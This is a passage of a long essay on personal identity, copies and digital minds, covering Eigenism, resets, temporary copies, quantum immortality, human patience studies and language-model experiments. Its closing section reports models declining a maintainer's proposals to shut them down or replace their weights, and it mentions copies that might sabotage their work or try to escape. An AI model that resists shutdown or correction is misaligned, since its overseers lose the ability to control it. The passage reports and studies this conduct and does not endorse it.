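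Hendrycks turns the graded view into a formula. On this theory, which he calls Eigenism, an agent should maximise

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of being i, and c(i) is a weight from 0 to 1 for how much of the agent's identity that being carries. Pure selfishness gives the running process a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight. Hendrycks expects weights in between, with friends and relatives getting some weight because they share history with the agent.

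The simplest version treats an identity as a collection of independent pieces of information, such as a private memory or a rare skill. When several running minds carry the same piece, they divide the credit for it equally:

c(i) = (1 ÷ H) × Σ h(X) ÷ n(X)

The sum covers the pieces X that i shares with the agent. Here h(X) is the amount of information in a piece, H is the total for the agent's identity, and n(X) is the number of running minds that carry the piece. The rule applies the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors to a joint result.

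Suppose two identical copies each have a wellbeing of 10. Each gets half the credit, so S is ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. If their owner erases one, the other gets all the credit and S is still 10. Erasing the last copy reduces S to zero. Hendrycks compares this to shredding the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, where the play survives until the final copy is shredded.

The result depends entirely on sharing the credit, as the table shows.

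| Situation | S with shared credit | S if every copy counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies, wellbeing 10 each | 10 | 20 |
| One of them erased | 10 | 10 |
| Both erased | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies, wellbeing 10 and 9 | 9.5 | 19 |
| The less happy one erased | 10 | 10 |

Hendrycks acknowledges that a penalty for redundancy isn't essential to Eigenism. With the penalty, the agent maximises the average wellbeing of its identical copies, so it gains by erasing a happy copy that is slightly less happy than the rest.

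A blog post, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, raises this objection with worse cases. Under shared credit, making a million copies of a torture victim who all suffer the same torture adds nothing bad, because the copies only divide up the existing concern. The post also argues that killing you would still seem bad even if a copy of you existed elsewhere. Colin Bruce's book *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004) tests the same intuition with a case in which a scientist secretly duplicated you yesterday, gave the duplicate IQ tests for a few hours and then killed it. You have lost nothing, and shared credit implies that almost nothing bad happened, but the duplicate would probably disagree.

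Separate experience makes a copy's death count only slightly more. Suppose two copies have lived apart until a tenth of each one's identity is unique to it. If one dies, the other still carries 90% of the dead copy's identity, so S falls from 10 to 9 from the dead copy's point of view. As long as the other copy is doing equally well, the formula counts only the loss of memories that nobody else has, and ignores the rest of the life the dead copy would have led. This seems to undervalue a copy's own life, even if it correctly measures how much the survivor loses when the copy dies.

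If two copies share an identity, erasing one is a loss even for the survivor, because it shortens how long that identity can expect to last. If each copy independently faces a 2% chance of ending every year and nobody can make another, one copy lasts 50 years on average, while the last of two lasts 75, so erasing the spare shortens the identity's expected survival by 25 years. The loss is close to zero only if somebody can cheaply restart the mind from a stored state.

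Hendrycks extends the formula over time by adding up S at every future date. He argues that fading connectedness then provides a discount rate automatically, because information degrades as it passes through updates and compressed memories. He relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that if Z depends on X only through Y, Z can't contain more information about X than Y does. But the theorem allows the two amounts to be equal, as they are when software is copied exactly.

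A digital mind that learns new things without losing old ones keeps all of its original identity, since c measures only how much of the old pattern remains, so its automatic discount rate would be zero. Hendrycks also describes a pattern stored on only one server and lost when the hardware fails, but the risk of that loss is an ordinary hazard rate. Fading connectedness makes a mind impatient only if the mind forgets or changes its values, and a mind with good records might do little of either.

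### The nightly reset

Suppose a mind earns £100 a day and resets every midnight to the same morning state, but the reset doesn't affect its bank account. At nine in the evening, it can spend the money on a concert or leave it for the mind that starts in the morning.

If it cares only about the running process, it has no selfish reason to save. It also has only three hours to lose in an accident, so it should become careless about danger as midnight approaches. It might still save the money out of kindness, as people leave money to their children.

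The case is harder for a mind that cares about having any psychological continuer. The mind that starts tomorrow will continue from this morning's state, so nothing that happened this evening will influence its thoughts. If a continuer must develop out of the mind's present state, tonight's mind has none, and the reset is a death. If it's enough to develop out of the mind's recent past, the mind loses a day. Backups raise the same problem, because a restart from last night's copy continues last night's mind. The earlier formula for a backed-up mind's expected loss assumes the looser standard, since it counts only the loss of memories formed after the backup.

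If survival is a matter of connectedness, a mind that is reset every day can have more reason to save for the distant future than a mind that is never reset. Suppose a day's memories make up 0.1% of the reset mind's identity. Tonight's mind is then 99.9% connected to tomorrow's, and equally connected to the mind that will start from the same state fifty years from now. A mind that runs without resets but loses 2% of its links each year will be only 36% connected to itself after fifty years. The reset mind will not remember having saved, and it should save only for things it can enjoy within a day, which excludes a language course.

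The same reasoning could make resets look better than an ordinary life. If every year brings the same wellbeing and there is no other discounting, a mind that forgets 2% a year values an endless future about as much as fifty years at full weight, while a reset mind places no limit on its value. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* makes a similar objection to Eigenism, which seems to favour a machine that keeps your life the same over moving to a country where you would have friends and achievements but live very differently. Hendrycks could answer that repeating one day for ever would also lower wellbeing, but it would have to fall a long way to cancel the advantage of staying the same.

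A reset to a much older state is more serious. Hendrycks regards an update that wipes an AI's long-term memories as destruction followed by replacement, and expects a rational AI to resist it strongly. He recommends merging or ending temporary copies before they have much unique history to protect. An owner who wanted little resistance would therefore reset a mind every night rather than once a year.

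### Why caring about copies doesn't remove risk aversion

A mind that cares as much about its copies as about itself might seem free to gamble, since some of them will win. But suppose each copy keeps its own winnings and judges them by the same concave utility function u. If n copies all face the same gamble, their expected average wellbeing is

(1 ÷ n) × Σ E[u(xᵢ)] = E[u(x)]

where xᵢ is what copy i ends up with. The right-hand side is the expected wellbeing of a single mind, so the family ranks every gamble just as one mind would. This is true whether the copies win and lose separately or together.

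With logarithmic utility, the earlier coin toss that leaves a mind with £50,000 or £200,000 was worth the same as £100,000 for certain. If a thousand copies each toss a coin, they will own about £125,000 each on average, but about half of them will have £50,000. Their average wellbeing will be about the same as if they all had £100,000, so they should still choose a certain £110,000 each over the toss.

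If the n copies instead pool their winnings and divide them equally, and the tosses are independent, each with variance σ², then each share has variance σ² ÷ n.

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of each share | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|
| One mind, or any number without pooling | £75,000 | £100,000 |
| Two copies pool | £53,000 | £111,800 |
| Ten copies pool | £23,700 | £122,600 |
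| A hundred copies pool | £7,500 | £124,800 |
| A hundred copies pool but share one toss | £75,000 | £100,000 |

Ten copies who pool their winnings should take the toss over the £110,000. If the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, the variance of each share is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n), where σ² is the variance of a single toss and n is the number of copies. At a correlation of 25%, the standard deviation of each share never falls below £37,500, however many copies join.

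Copies can make this agreement without caring about one another, just as strangers pool their risks when they buy insurance. Even a mind that cares only about its own running process should sign before the toss. Concern for the other copies matters afterwards, when a winner with £200,000 owes the pool £75,000 and might prefer not to pay.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* discusses a related point by the physicist Sean Carroll about branches of reality. If you lose a dollar on this branch, it is little comfort that another version of you won a million, because after the split you are different people. Unlike branches, copies can send each other money if they have agreed to and somebody enforces the agreement.

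Risks to the copies' existence can reverse these attitudes. Suppose a thousand identical copies must choose between losing 999 of them for certain and a 1% chance of losing them all. With shared credit, the first option loses no value and the second loses an expected 1% of S. If every copy counts fully, the first loses 99.9% of the total value and the second still loses an expected 1%. Shared credit therefore favors the certain loss and full counting favors the gamble, although both rules evaluate outcomes for the whole family.

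Hendrycks also considers a version of Eigenism that applies a curve to each being's wellbeing before weighting it. For an easily restored copy, the curve is nearly straight, so the agent is almost neutral about risks to that copy's wellbeing. For an irreplaceable being, such as a spouse, the curve is logarithmic. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, Hendrycks says that no finite gain to others could justify destroying such a being. But when he extends the curve to negative wellbeing, he replaces ln(w) with ln(w + 1), which is zero when w is zero. Losing a spouse with a wellbeing of 9 then counts as a loss of about 2.3 before weighting, which a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh.

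### The temporary copy's point of view

Karnofsky imagines somebody with a deadline who orders a temporary copy of themselves after half listening to the company's explanation. They go to sleep that night, and the copy wakes in a hotel room with a link to a video call. When the original asks on the call for the first half of a report, the copy protests, "I didn't want to BE the copy!"

The original argues that the copy will have dinner with its favourite people and go to sleep, and that tomorrow somebody with the same body, memories and friends will wake up, missing only one day. The original compares this with ordinary sleep. But someone who wakes from ordinary sleep has a mind that developed from the one that went to bed, while the mind that wakes up here developed from the original's day and has nothing in it from the copy's. The comparison works for a mind that cares about connectedness,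 since a day is a small part of a life, but it doesn't help if survival requires a continuer of the mind that sat down to dinner.

The original's last argument is that they both agreed to this. Before the copying there was one person, who could expect to have two continuers and had a reason to weigh the interests of both. Afterwards, each knows which one it is, and a deal that looked good in advance may still be bad for the copy.

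Whether the agreement binds the copy depends on the theory of survival. If only the running process matters, the copy did not exist when the agreement was signed, and remembering the signing does not commit it, just as a parent's signature does not commit a child. If psychological continuers inherit what matters, the copy should, it seems, inherit the signer's promises along with the signer's friends and savings. On the graded view, the promise might bind the copy almost fully on the first day and less after years apart. A copy that cares about the whole family has a reason to finish the report whether or not it promised.

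Even a binding promise requires proper consent. The person in the sketch barely listened and, when pressed, admits they pictured themselves as the permanent one. Karnofsky thinks most people would imagine this conversation before agreeing, and suggests the company require consultations. A tougher problem is that the copy can't withdraw. If it refuses to work, it spends the day in the hotel, loses its restaurant reservation and still ends that night.

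In Karnofsky's example, the original therefore offers the copy two other options. The copy can do the work and then retire to a community that runs very slowly, with copies of most of the important people in its life. Or it can stay at normal speed as the original's twin, but then neither may ever make a temporary copy again. These options make refusal a real choice, but the second also restricts the original, so both have a reason to be honest with themselves beforehand.

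An employer also has a practical reason to care what the copy believes. A copy that thinks it will die that night and cares only about itself has little to lose from sabotage or a reckless attempt to escape. The original's legal consent would not make such a copy safe to work with.

### Counting only the survivors

One way of thinking about survival, drawn from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, would make almost any deadly gamble attractive. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens on its own branch of reality. So if you shared a box with Schrödinger's cat for an hour, with a 50% chance that a radioactive atom would decay and release poison, you would live on one branch and die on another.

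In a 2001 lecture, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that if the many-worlds interpretation is true, you should expect to survive. He wrote that nobody should expect the experience of being dead, "because there is no such experience". The blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes his suggestion that somebody fairly sure of the theory could test it by wandering about on a busy road just after closing time. Lewis thought the implication was a reason to hope the theory was false.

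Someone who counts only surviving branches drops the deaths from the calculation and rescales the remaining probability to 1. The chance of death then disappears from the earlier rule for dangerous jobs, so any extra pay is enough. The worker at the chemical plant would accept a 2% or even a 99% risk of death for one extra pound. Injuries would still count, because an injured person has experiences, so the worker would choose a 50% chance of instant death over a 1% chance of losing a hand.

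Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, replies to a similar argument by Peter J. Lewis. Papineau sees no reason to leave out branches on which you have no successor. If a branch with your future experiences is good, a branch without them is worse, and a decision only requires comparing the two. If the absence of experience were a reason to ignore death, it would apply just as well in a single world, and nobody should fear Russian roulette. He calls leaving out these branches and rescaling the probabilities of the rest "premature renormalization". Someone deciding whether to get into the box faces a 50% chance of death, even though a survivor can later be certain of having lived.

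*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends survivor-only reasoning by separating two questions. "What should I expect to happen?" covers every branch, while "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" covers only branches where you have a successor. The paper compares the second question to asking what sort of home you could give a child if you had one, for which childless futures are irrelevant. It concedes that, judged from outside, people who reason this way will more often fail to stay alive, but it finds no argument showing that their preferences are objectively irrational.

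The comparison with a child seems to count against the paper's position. Knowing what home a child would have isn't enough to decide whether to have the child. Similarly, knowing what a survivor will experience isn't enough to decide whether to enter the box, because entering affects how much of the future contains a survivor.

A digital mind could face such a choice without quantum mechanics, as in the earlier lottery where copies pool their savings and all but one are erased. *Expecting Immortality* considers a person who splits in two, one of whom is promptly shot. If that one dies before waking, the person should expect only the other's future. If it sees the bullet coming, the person should also partly expect that experience, with nothing after it. Likewise, erasing the losing copies before they have run is much the same as never making them. But if a hundred copies run for even an hour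 before the draw, each faces a 99% chance of ending and has strong reason to object.

A family of copies that gambled like this would also misjudge the odds. Every copy still running would remember only wins, even after a thousand rounds, so its memories would be no evidence that the gamble was safe. To learn the true risk, the survivors would need a record of how many copies they had started with.

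## How people's sense of a future self affects patience and fear of death

Parfit thought people could reasonably give less weight to their future as their psychological connection to their future self weakens. Psychologists can test whether people actually do this. If they do, people who expect to change a lot should prefer earlier rewards, and should become more willing to wait if they come to expect less change. An emulation would start with its original's habits of thought, so if people choose this way, emulations probably would too.

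### Do people who expect to change want rewards sooner?

In a study published in 2003, Shane Frederick asked people how similar they expected to be to their present selves at various future dates, and what sum on each date would be worth as much to them as $100 the next day. Those who expected to change little were hardly more patient than the others.

Bartels and Rips (2010), in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, put similar questions to 39 students. They found that each student's patience was usually lowest over the periods in which that student expected to change most. The median correlation was −0.65, and a comparable analysis of Frederick's data gave −0.91. When they compared students with one another, as Frederick had, they found a significant link at only one of the delays.

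The correlation within each student is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people expect to change faster in the next few years than in later decades, and most discount the next few years more steeply. As Bartels and Rips acknowledge, two curves that start steep and then flatten will correlate even if neither affects the other. The periods also differed in length, which affects discounting. In a follow-up with 53 students and equal periods of seven years, the correlation weakened to −0.34. When students directly rated how alike they would be at the start and end of each period, it was −0.11 and no longer significant.

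Bartels and Rips invented six characters to separate the effect of personal change from that of the passage of time. Each character would go through one upheaval, such as a religious conversion or a return home after a kidnapping, in 10, 20 or 30 years. Students chose between earlier and later payments on the characters' behalf. On a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the most patient, they averaged 2.86 for periods that contained an upheaval and 3.18 for the rest. An upheaval might also make money harder to collect or less useful, so another study used events selected to avoid these side effects. The averages were then 2.96 and 3.11, a smaller but still statistically significant difference. However, these students were choosing for fictional people and had nothing of their own at stake.

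### Making people doubt that they will stay the same

Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves and then measured how patient they were. Shortly before graduation, 141 students read either that leaving college transforms a person's core identity or that it barely changes it. They then chose between a $120 gift card the next week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one of them would win a card they had chosen. On average, students who had read about transformation wanted an extra $67 to wait, compared with $51 for the others.

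Two other experiments did not tell people what to believe. Participants judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay the same over the next year. Ten reasons seem harder to find, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they would change. The table shows the results of all three experiments on the same measure.

| Participants | What they did first | $100 in a year, if less connected | $100 in a year, if more connected |
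|---|---|---|---|
| 141 graduating students | Read about identity after college | $64 now | $70 now |
| 97 students | Considered ten or two reasons | $48 now | $65 now |
| 71 adults | Considered ten or two reasons | $54 now | $66 now |

People who expect to change might also want a gift card early because they don't know what they will like next year. Bartels and Urminsky tested this with 118 young adults, half of whom could switch the card to a different shop when it became usable. Being able to switch made people more patient, as expected if they were unsure of their tastes. But reading that identity is unstable reduced patience by about the same amount whether or not they could switch.

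Even the groups that felt more connected to their future selves gave answers that imply yearly discount rates between 43% and 54%, so doubts about identity seem to add to an impatience that has other causes. In the experiment with 71 adults, feeling less connected lowered the value of money a year away but had no clear effect on present bias. A digital mind that kept all its memories and aims might therefore still find it hard to turn down an immediate reward.

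The effect may also be larger than the theory predicts. Bartels and Urminsky propose that people value a future reward in proportion to how much of themselves they expect to survive. In the experiment with 97 students, the two groups' ratings of connectedness differed by less than half a point on a six-point scale. If the scale runs evenly from no overlap to complete overlap, the less connected group should have valued the $100 at about $58, but they valued it at $48. The scale may be crude, or considering ten reasons may have changed something besides connectedness.

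All these experiments were small, and most of their results were only moderately significant, so the true effects could be weaker. Later attempts to confirm related findings have often failed. In *To Know and to Care*, Bartels and Urminsky (2015) reported that reminding people what else their money could buy reduced their spending more if they felt connected to their future selves. In a 2026 replication for SCORE, a project that checks published social science, the reminders reduced spending, but connectedness made no difference to how much.

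Quinten (2020), in *Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making*, repeated two experiments in which people wrote a short letter to their future selves. The new experiments had 314 and 463 participants, two and a half times the original numbers. Writing the letter reduced neither delinquent choices nor risky investments, although in the investment experiment it made people's future selves more vivid to them. This is evidence against the idea that a closer bond with one's future self makes a mind more cautious.

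### Savings and photographs of old age

People who feel similar to their future selves tend to have more money. *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow* (Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues, 2009) measured this feeling with pairs of overlapping circles. Among 65 students who took part twice, those who chose circles with more overlap were later more willing to wait for hypothetical payments (a correlation of 0.42). In a test with real money and only 40 people, the correlation was 0.30, just short of significance by the usual two-sided standard. Among 155 adults around San Francisco, felt similarity to the future self had a correlation of 0.34 with assets, or 0.23 after adjusting for age.

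The link with savings has held up in a much larger sample. Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel (2025), in *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity*, used a survey in which 6,394 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would be the same person in five years. People who gave higher ratings tended to have larger savings, but the estimated association fell by three-quarters after adjustments for income, age, education, financial knowledge and habits. After these adjustments, people one standard deviation above average were only 3.4 percentage points more likely to have over $1,000 saved. The adjustments may remove too much, since feeling connected to a future self could lead someone to form a saving habit. But savings could also produce the feeling, because a financially secure person has less reason to expect upheaval.

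The average rating was 68. If we read this as keeping 68% of one's links after five years, people expect to lose about 8% a year. Subtracting that from the 33% average discount rate in experiments leaves 25%. At that rate, £120 next year is worth £96 today, so an emulation that lost no links but was otherwise like the average volunteer would still take £100 now rather than wait for the £120.

Differences between age groups don't fit the theory well. The average rating rose from 55 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 83 among people over 75, which on the same reading means a loss of 12% a year for the young and 4% for the old. That difference is larger than the yearly risk of death for most people in their late seventies, so under the theory they should be more patient than the young even though they have less time left. *Temporal discounting and self-continuity* compared 67 younger and 52 older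 adults. The older group felt more continuous with their future selves but discounted more steeply. People who felt more continuous discounted less only in the younger group.

If feeling close to their future selves makes people save more, seeing a picture of that self might help them save. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues (2011) showed people digitally aged images of themselves. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, working-age adults who saw the images allocated about a third more of their pay to retirement, and participants in a virtual-reality version saved about twice as much. But the allocations were hypothetical, according to the Money and Pensions Service's *Increasing saving with 'future-self' computer aged photos*.

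The effect nearly disappears with real savings. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 48,853 holders of Mexican retirement accounts. Half received messages inviting them to take a selfie and see themselves about twenty years older, and the rest received ordinary reminders to save. The invitation had no significant effect on whether people signed up for regular deposits or made any voluntary contribution, the two main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance. It did raise the share making a one-off contribution from 1.5% to 1.7% (355 versus 412 people).

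The researchers added that last outcome after registering the study, and the result would not pass a standard correction for testing three outcomes. Even if the photographs caused all 57 extra contributions, fewer than one in a hundred of the 6,843 people who took a selfie saved because of them. *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings behavior?* (Kausel, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap between stated intentions and actual saving among 415 customers of an investment firm. Texts and aged images made customers more inclined to say they would save, but the amount they invested rose only modestly and briefly.

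### Patience without memories or an imagined future

A motorcycle accident left a Canadian man known as K.C. unable to remember any event in his life or imagine events in his future. In 2012 Donna Kwan, Carl Craver and their colleagues asked him to choose between smaller immediate payments and larger delayed ones. He discounted the delayed payments about as steeply and consistently as people without brain damage, although he couldn't imagine what he would do with the money or explain why he would wait for it. A follow-up in 2013 reported similar results for a few other people with amnesia.

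Imagination can influence patience. Healthy people often become more willing to wait for a payment when a researcher reminds them of something they have planned for around the time it is due. In 2015, Kwan and her colleagues found that such reminders also worked for some people with amnesia, while Daniela Palombo and her colleagues found no benefit in the patients they tested. Whether or not reminders help people with amnesia, one of them, K.C., could value a future reward without picturing himself receiving it.

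This suggests that losing its memories at each reset need not make a mind impatient. If it starts every morning with the same general knowledge and way of valuing money, it may save for next year much as K.C. would have. K.C. also kept a sense of what he was like. The psychologist Endel Tulving found in 1993 that K.C. described his own personality much as his mother described it, even though the accident had changed him and he remembered nothing he had done since. His connection to his future self may therefore have depended more on character than on memories.

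But K.C. was never reset to an earlier state, and nobody told him that the person who would collect the money might not be him. A digital mind that regarded a midnight reset as its death could have all of K.C.'s habits and still spend its wages before midnight instead of saving them.

The samples are also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Healthy people's discount rates vary so much that one patient can fall within the normal range even after a large change. If the natural logarithms of people's rates have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example about choosing whom to scan, an injury that doubled a typical person's rate would move them only from the 50th percentile to about the 76th. Researchers who had not tested them before the injury would see nothing unusual.

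### Buddhists who deny a lasting self

Parfit reported that his own death seemed less bad to him after he stopped believing in a deep, separate self. If beliefs can have this effect, an employer might hope to make emulations fearless by teaching them that they survive as long as a copy does. Buddhism offers a way to test whether such beliefs reduce the fear of death, since it has taught for more than two thousand years that no lasting self exists.

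In a 2018 paper, Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger, Arun Rai and Jay Garfield compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied most strongly that the self continues over time. The researchers expected them to fear death less and to be more generous, but the monastics feared death significantly more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer.

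The result on generosity is especially surprising because Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) found in American studies that people who expected to change more gave more to others. Participants in those studies thought about how much they would change over the coming years, and most of their choices concerned charitable donations. Giving away part of one's remaining life is a much greater sacrifice, and a belief that makes people more willing to give money may not make them more willing to do that.

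The study can't show that the doctrine causes fear. People who are unusually afraid of death may be drawn to monasteries, and monastic training involves thinking about death a lot. Many Tibetan Buddhists expect to be reborn, possibly somewhere terrible. Buddhist teachers generally hold that agreeing with the doctrine is only a first step and that fear fades through long meditation, which most of the monastics had not practised intensively. The answers about giving up life were also hypothetical.

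Even so, these people had studied the doctrine seriously and sincerely endorsed it, and they still feared death. We should therefore not assume that accepting a theory about copies will stop an emulation from fearing its own end. The comparison is imperfect, because the Buddhists believed that no one lasts, whereas the emulation would believe that it will survive through its copies.

### What people say about copies and uploads

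Philosophers were no more united about survival in the 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers than in the 2009 survey. In 2020, 35% leaned towards the view that a person survives the teleporter and 40% towards the view that the person dies. When asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 27% leaned towards survival and 54% towards death. If emulations came mainly from people who shared the majority's view, many would wake up believing that their originals had died and might be wary of relying on a backup.

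People's judgments about whether someone is still the same person depend heavily on the details of the scenario. In experiments that Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips reported in 2005, people were more willing to say that an accident victim was still the same person if his memories survived, but they were less willing to say so if the memories had been copied to a computer than if they remained in his transplanted brain. Sara Weaver and John Turri found in 2018 that many people accept that one person can continue as two people in different places, which philosophers usually rule out. People who think this way could regard both a backup and the original as themselves.

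Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues found in 2018 that people who were more anxious about death tended to be more accepting of uploading. Some may see it as an escape from death, which would make fearful people more likely to become emulations. A population of emulations could then begin with more fear of death than the general public, even if most of its members trusted their backups.

These surveys are weaker evidence than the gift-card experiments, because nobody gains or loses anything by calling a fictional duplicate the same person. People's opinions can also conflict. In 2010 Nichols and Michael Bruno found that, when asked in general terms what survival requires, people tended to mention memories and other mental traits. Given a story like Williams's, in which someone loses his memories before being tortured, many of the same people said that he would still feel the pain.

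The closest real choice people face today is whether to pay for brain preservation. Only a few thousand people have signed up for cryonics, in which a company freezes the body or brain after death in the hope of later revival. Signing up costs money, but the decision doesn't isolate beliefs about identity, because people who refuse may doubt that revival will ever work. A better test would be whether workers who call a restored copy "me" in a survey would also accept a dangerous job for only slightly more pay once they had a reliable backup.

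## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can run a version of that test on language models. They can already copy and reset a model, and they can also retrain it to describe itself differently and check whether its choices change. As with other digital minds, researchers can study what models choose without settling whether models are conscious.

Unlike emulations, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and then from further training that their makers design. Their choices could therefore reflect human habits, this further training or their own circumstances.

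### Changing what a model calls itself

When a model writes "I", the word could refer to several things. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five publicly downloadable models to give five different answers: the model's weights, the running process and its current conversation, the whole family of past and future versions, the model's goal, or its stable preferences. These answers resemble the theories of survival described earlier.

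Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was and when it would end. The weights version learned, for example, that it ends when its exact weights no longer exist anywhere. Another AI model checked the answers for statements of preference, intention or value, so the training included no instruction to avoid ending.

Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things, such as by replacing the weights or stopping the process. The change would not affect the quality of the model's work. They asked the model to approve or decline. The table shows how often the five models declined, on average.

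| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Version that identifies with it | Average of the other four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| The running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| The model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| The goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| The preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report that, compared with the untrained models, training raised the rejection rate by 45 percentage points for weights and 52 for the running process. The rates they list for each model give smaller gains of 18 and 32 points. The larger figures are close to the gaps between each version and the other four trained versions. Training therefore seems to have made models more protective of what they identified with in three of the five cases, and often readier to give up the rest.

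Hao and Ho also asked about copies. The maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work either to an identical deployment running elsewhere or to an unrelated model. They also asked whether the identical deployment was the model itself, and whether to make an extra copy that would do no useful work.

| Version | Calls an identical deployment itself | Accepts replacement by it | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an extra copy of itself |
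|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The 47% for untrained models is an average of rates from 0% to 100%. In one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all four versions whose self-conception allowed them to regard a copy as themselves accepted an identical replacement less often than the untrained model did. The preference for a copy over a stranger is more reliable, appearing in all twenty combinations of a model with one of those four self-conceptions. Untrained models showed no such preference on average.

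This is roughly what the case for backups predicts. Part of the result nearly repeats the training, since the weights version had learned that anything with the same weights was itself. But the models added the idea that a model should object to its own ending, which was not part of the training.

The models made choices in imaginary situations, with nothing to gain or lose, and another model classified their answers. Hao and Ho trained each version with only one random seed, so they can't estimate how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The scenarios contained no gambles. Accepting certain replacement by a copy is different from accepting a 2% chance of destruction for higher pay, and a model might do one without the other.

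### Choices between now and later

Tests of patience in language models mostly copy the tests used on people, which offer a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. *EconEvals* (2025) fits an interest rate to a model's answers and also scores how reliable those answers are. The reliability score is needed because a best-fitting rate means little if the answers don't follow any rate.

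*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve closely fits the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while an exponential curve fits them poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, since hyperbolic curves fall slowly at long delays. But its main analysis excluded models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

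Many models may belong in that excluded group. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. A longer wait should require a larger extra payment, but most of the models they tested did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B, a small model, required less extra payment for longer delays, even though it reasoned before answering. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, with only weak discounting over short delays.

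When researchers can fit a discount rate to their choices, models look more patient than people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-choice questionnaire and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human volunteers. Under the hyperbolic formula with the usual daily units, $100 in a month is worth about $72 now at the human rate of 0.013, and between $88 and $95 at the models' rates. Step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters but made one with 8 billion more patient.

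A model with a low discount rate can still plan badly. The same researchers offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. In some versions, the model had a deadline one to five years away, so only the earlier payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and its answer depended largely on which option was presented first. Only some of the most capable commercial models chose the earlier payment at least 95% of the time.

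Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to find what produced its preference. In one method, they transferred internal signals from a run with one time horizon into a run with another and checked whether the choice changed. Several methods pointed to parts of layers 17 to 35. At the markers between the user's message and the reply, the model's representation of many different horizons, from seconds to centuries, became a preference for one of the two options.

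Adding a fixed vector to the signals at layer 22 multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. When the model wrote freely, the vector shifted its advice from urgent fixes towards strategy, but at higher strength it made the writing worse. These results come from one small model, and the same layers carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been. The results still suggest that an operator could change a model's patience without changing how long it will run.

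Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models built to reason before answering, chose later rewards when a prompt told them to focus on the future. They adjusted less well to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. The models that followed these instructions correctly also tended to favour the future when they chose as an AI.

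### Choices between safe and risky options

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of risk, tested nine models from different companies. In the basic game, a model chose either a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens or a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens had no use outside the game. The researchers recorded how large the sure amount had to be for the model to choose it over the coin toss. A model that maximises its average winnings switches to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens, rather than the coin toss's average of 10, because the offers came in whole tokens.

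Newer models were mostly close to that figure. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Most older models could calculate the average too, but they more often departed from it because of details of the situation. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models give steadier answers because they apply the same calculation every time, which need not mean that they have a settled attitude to risk.

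Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious than other leading models, and its answers varied more when the researchers reworded or rearranged the question. It switched at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself, 7.98 for a person and 9.48 for another AI. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed a larger difference, switching at 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a person. How a model chooses for a customer may therefore be poor evidence of how it would choose for itself.

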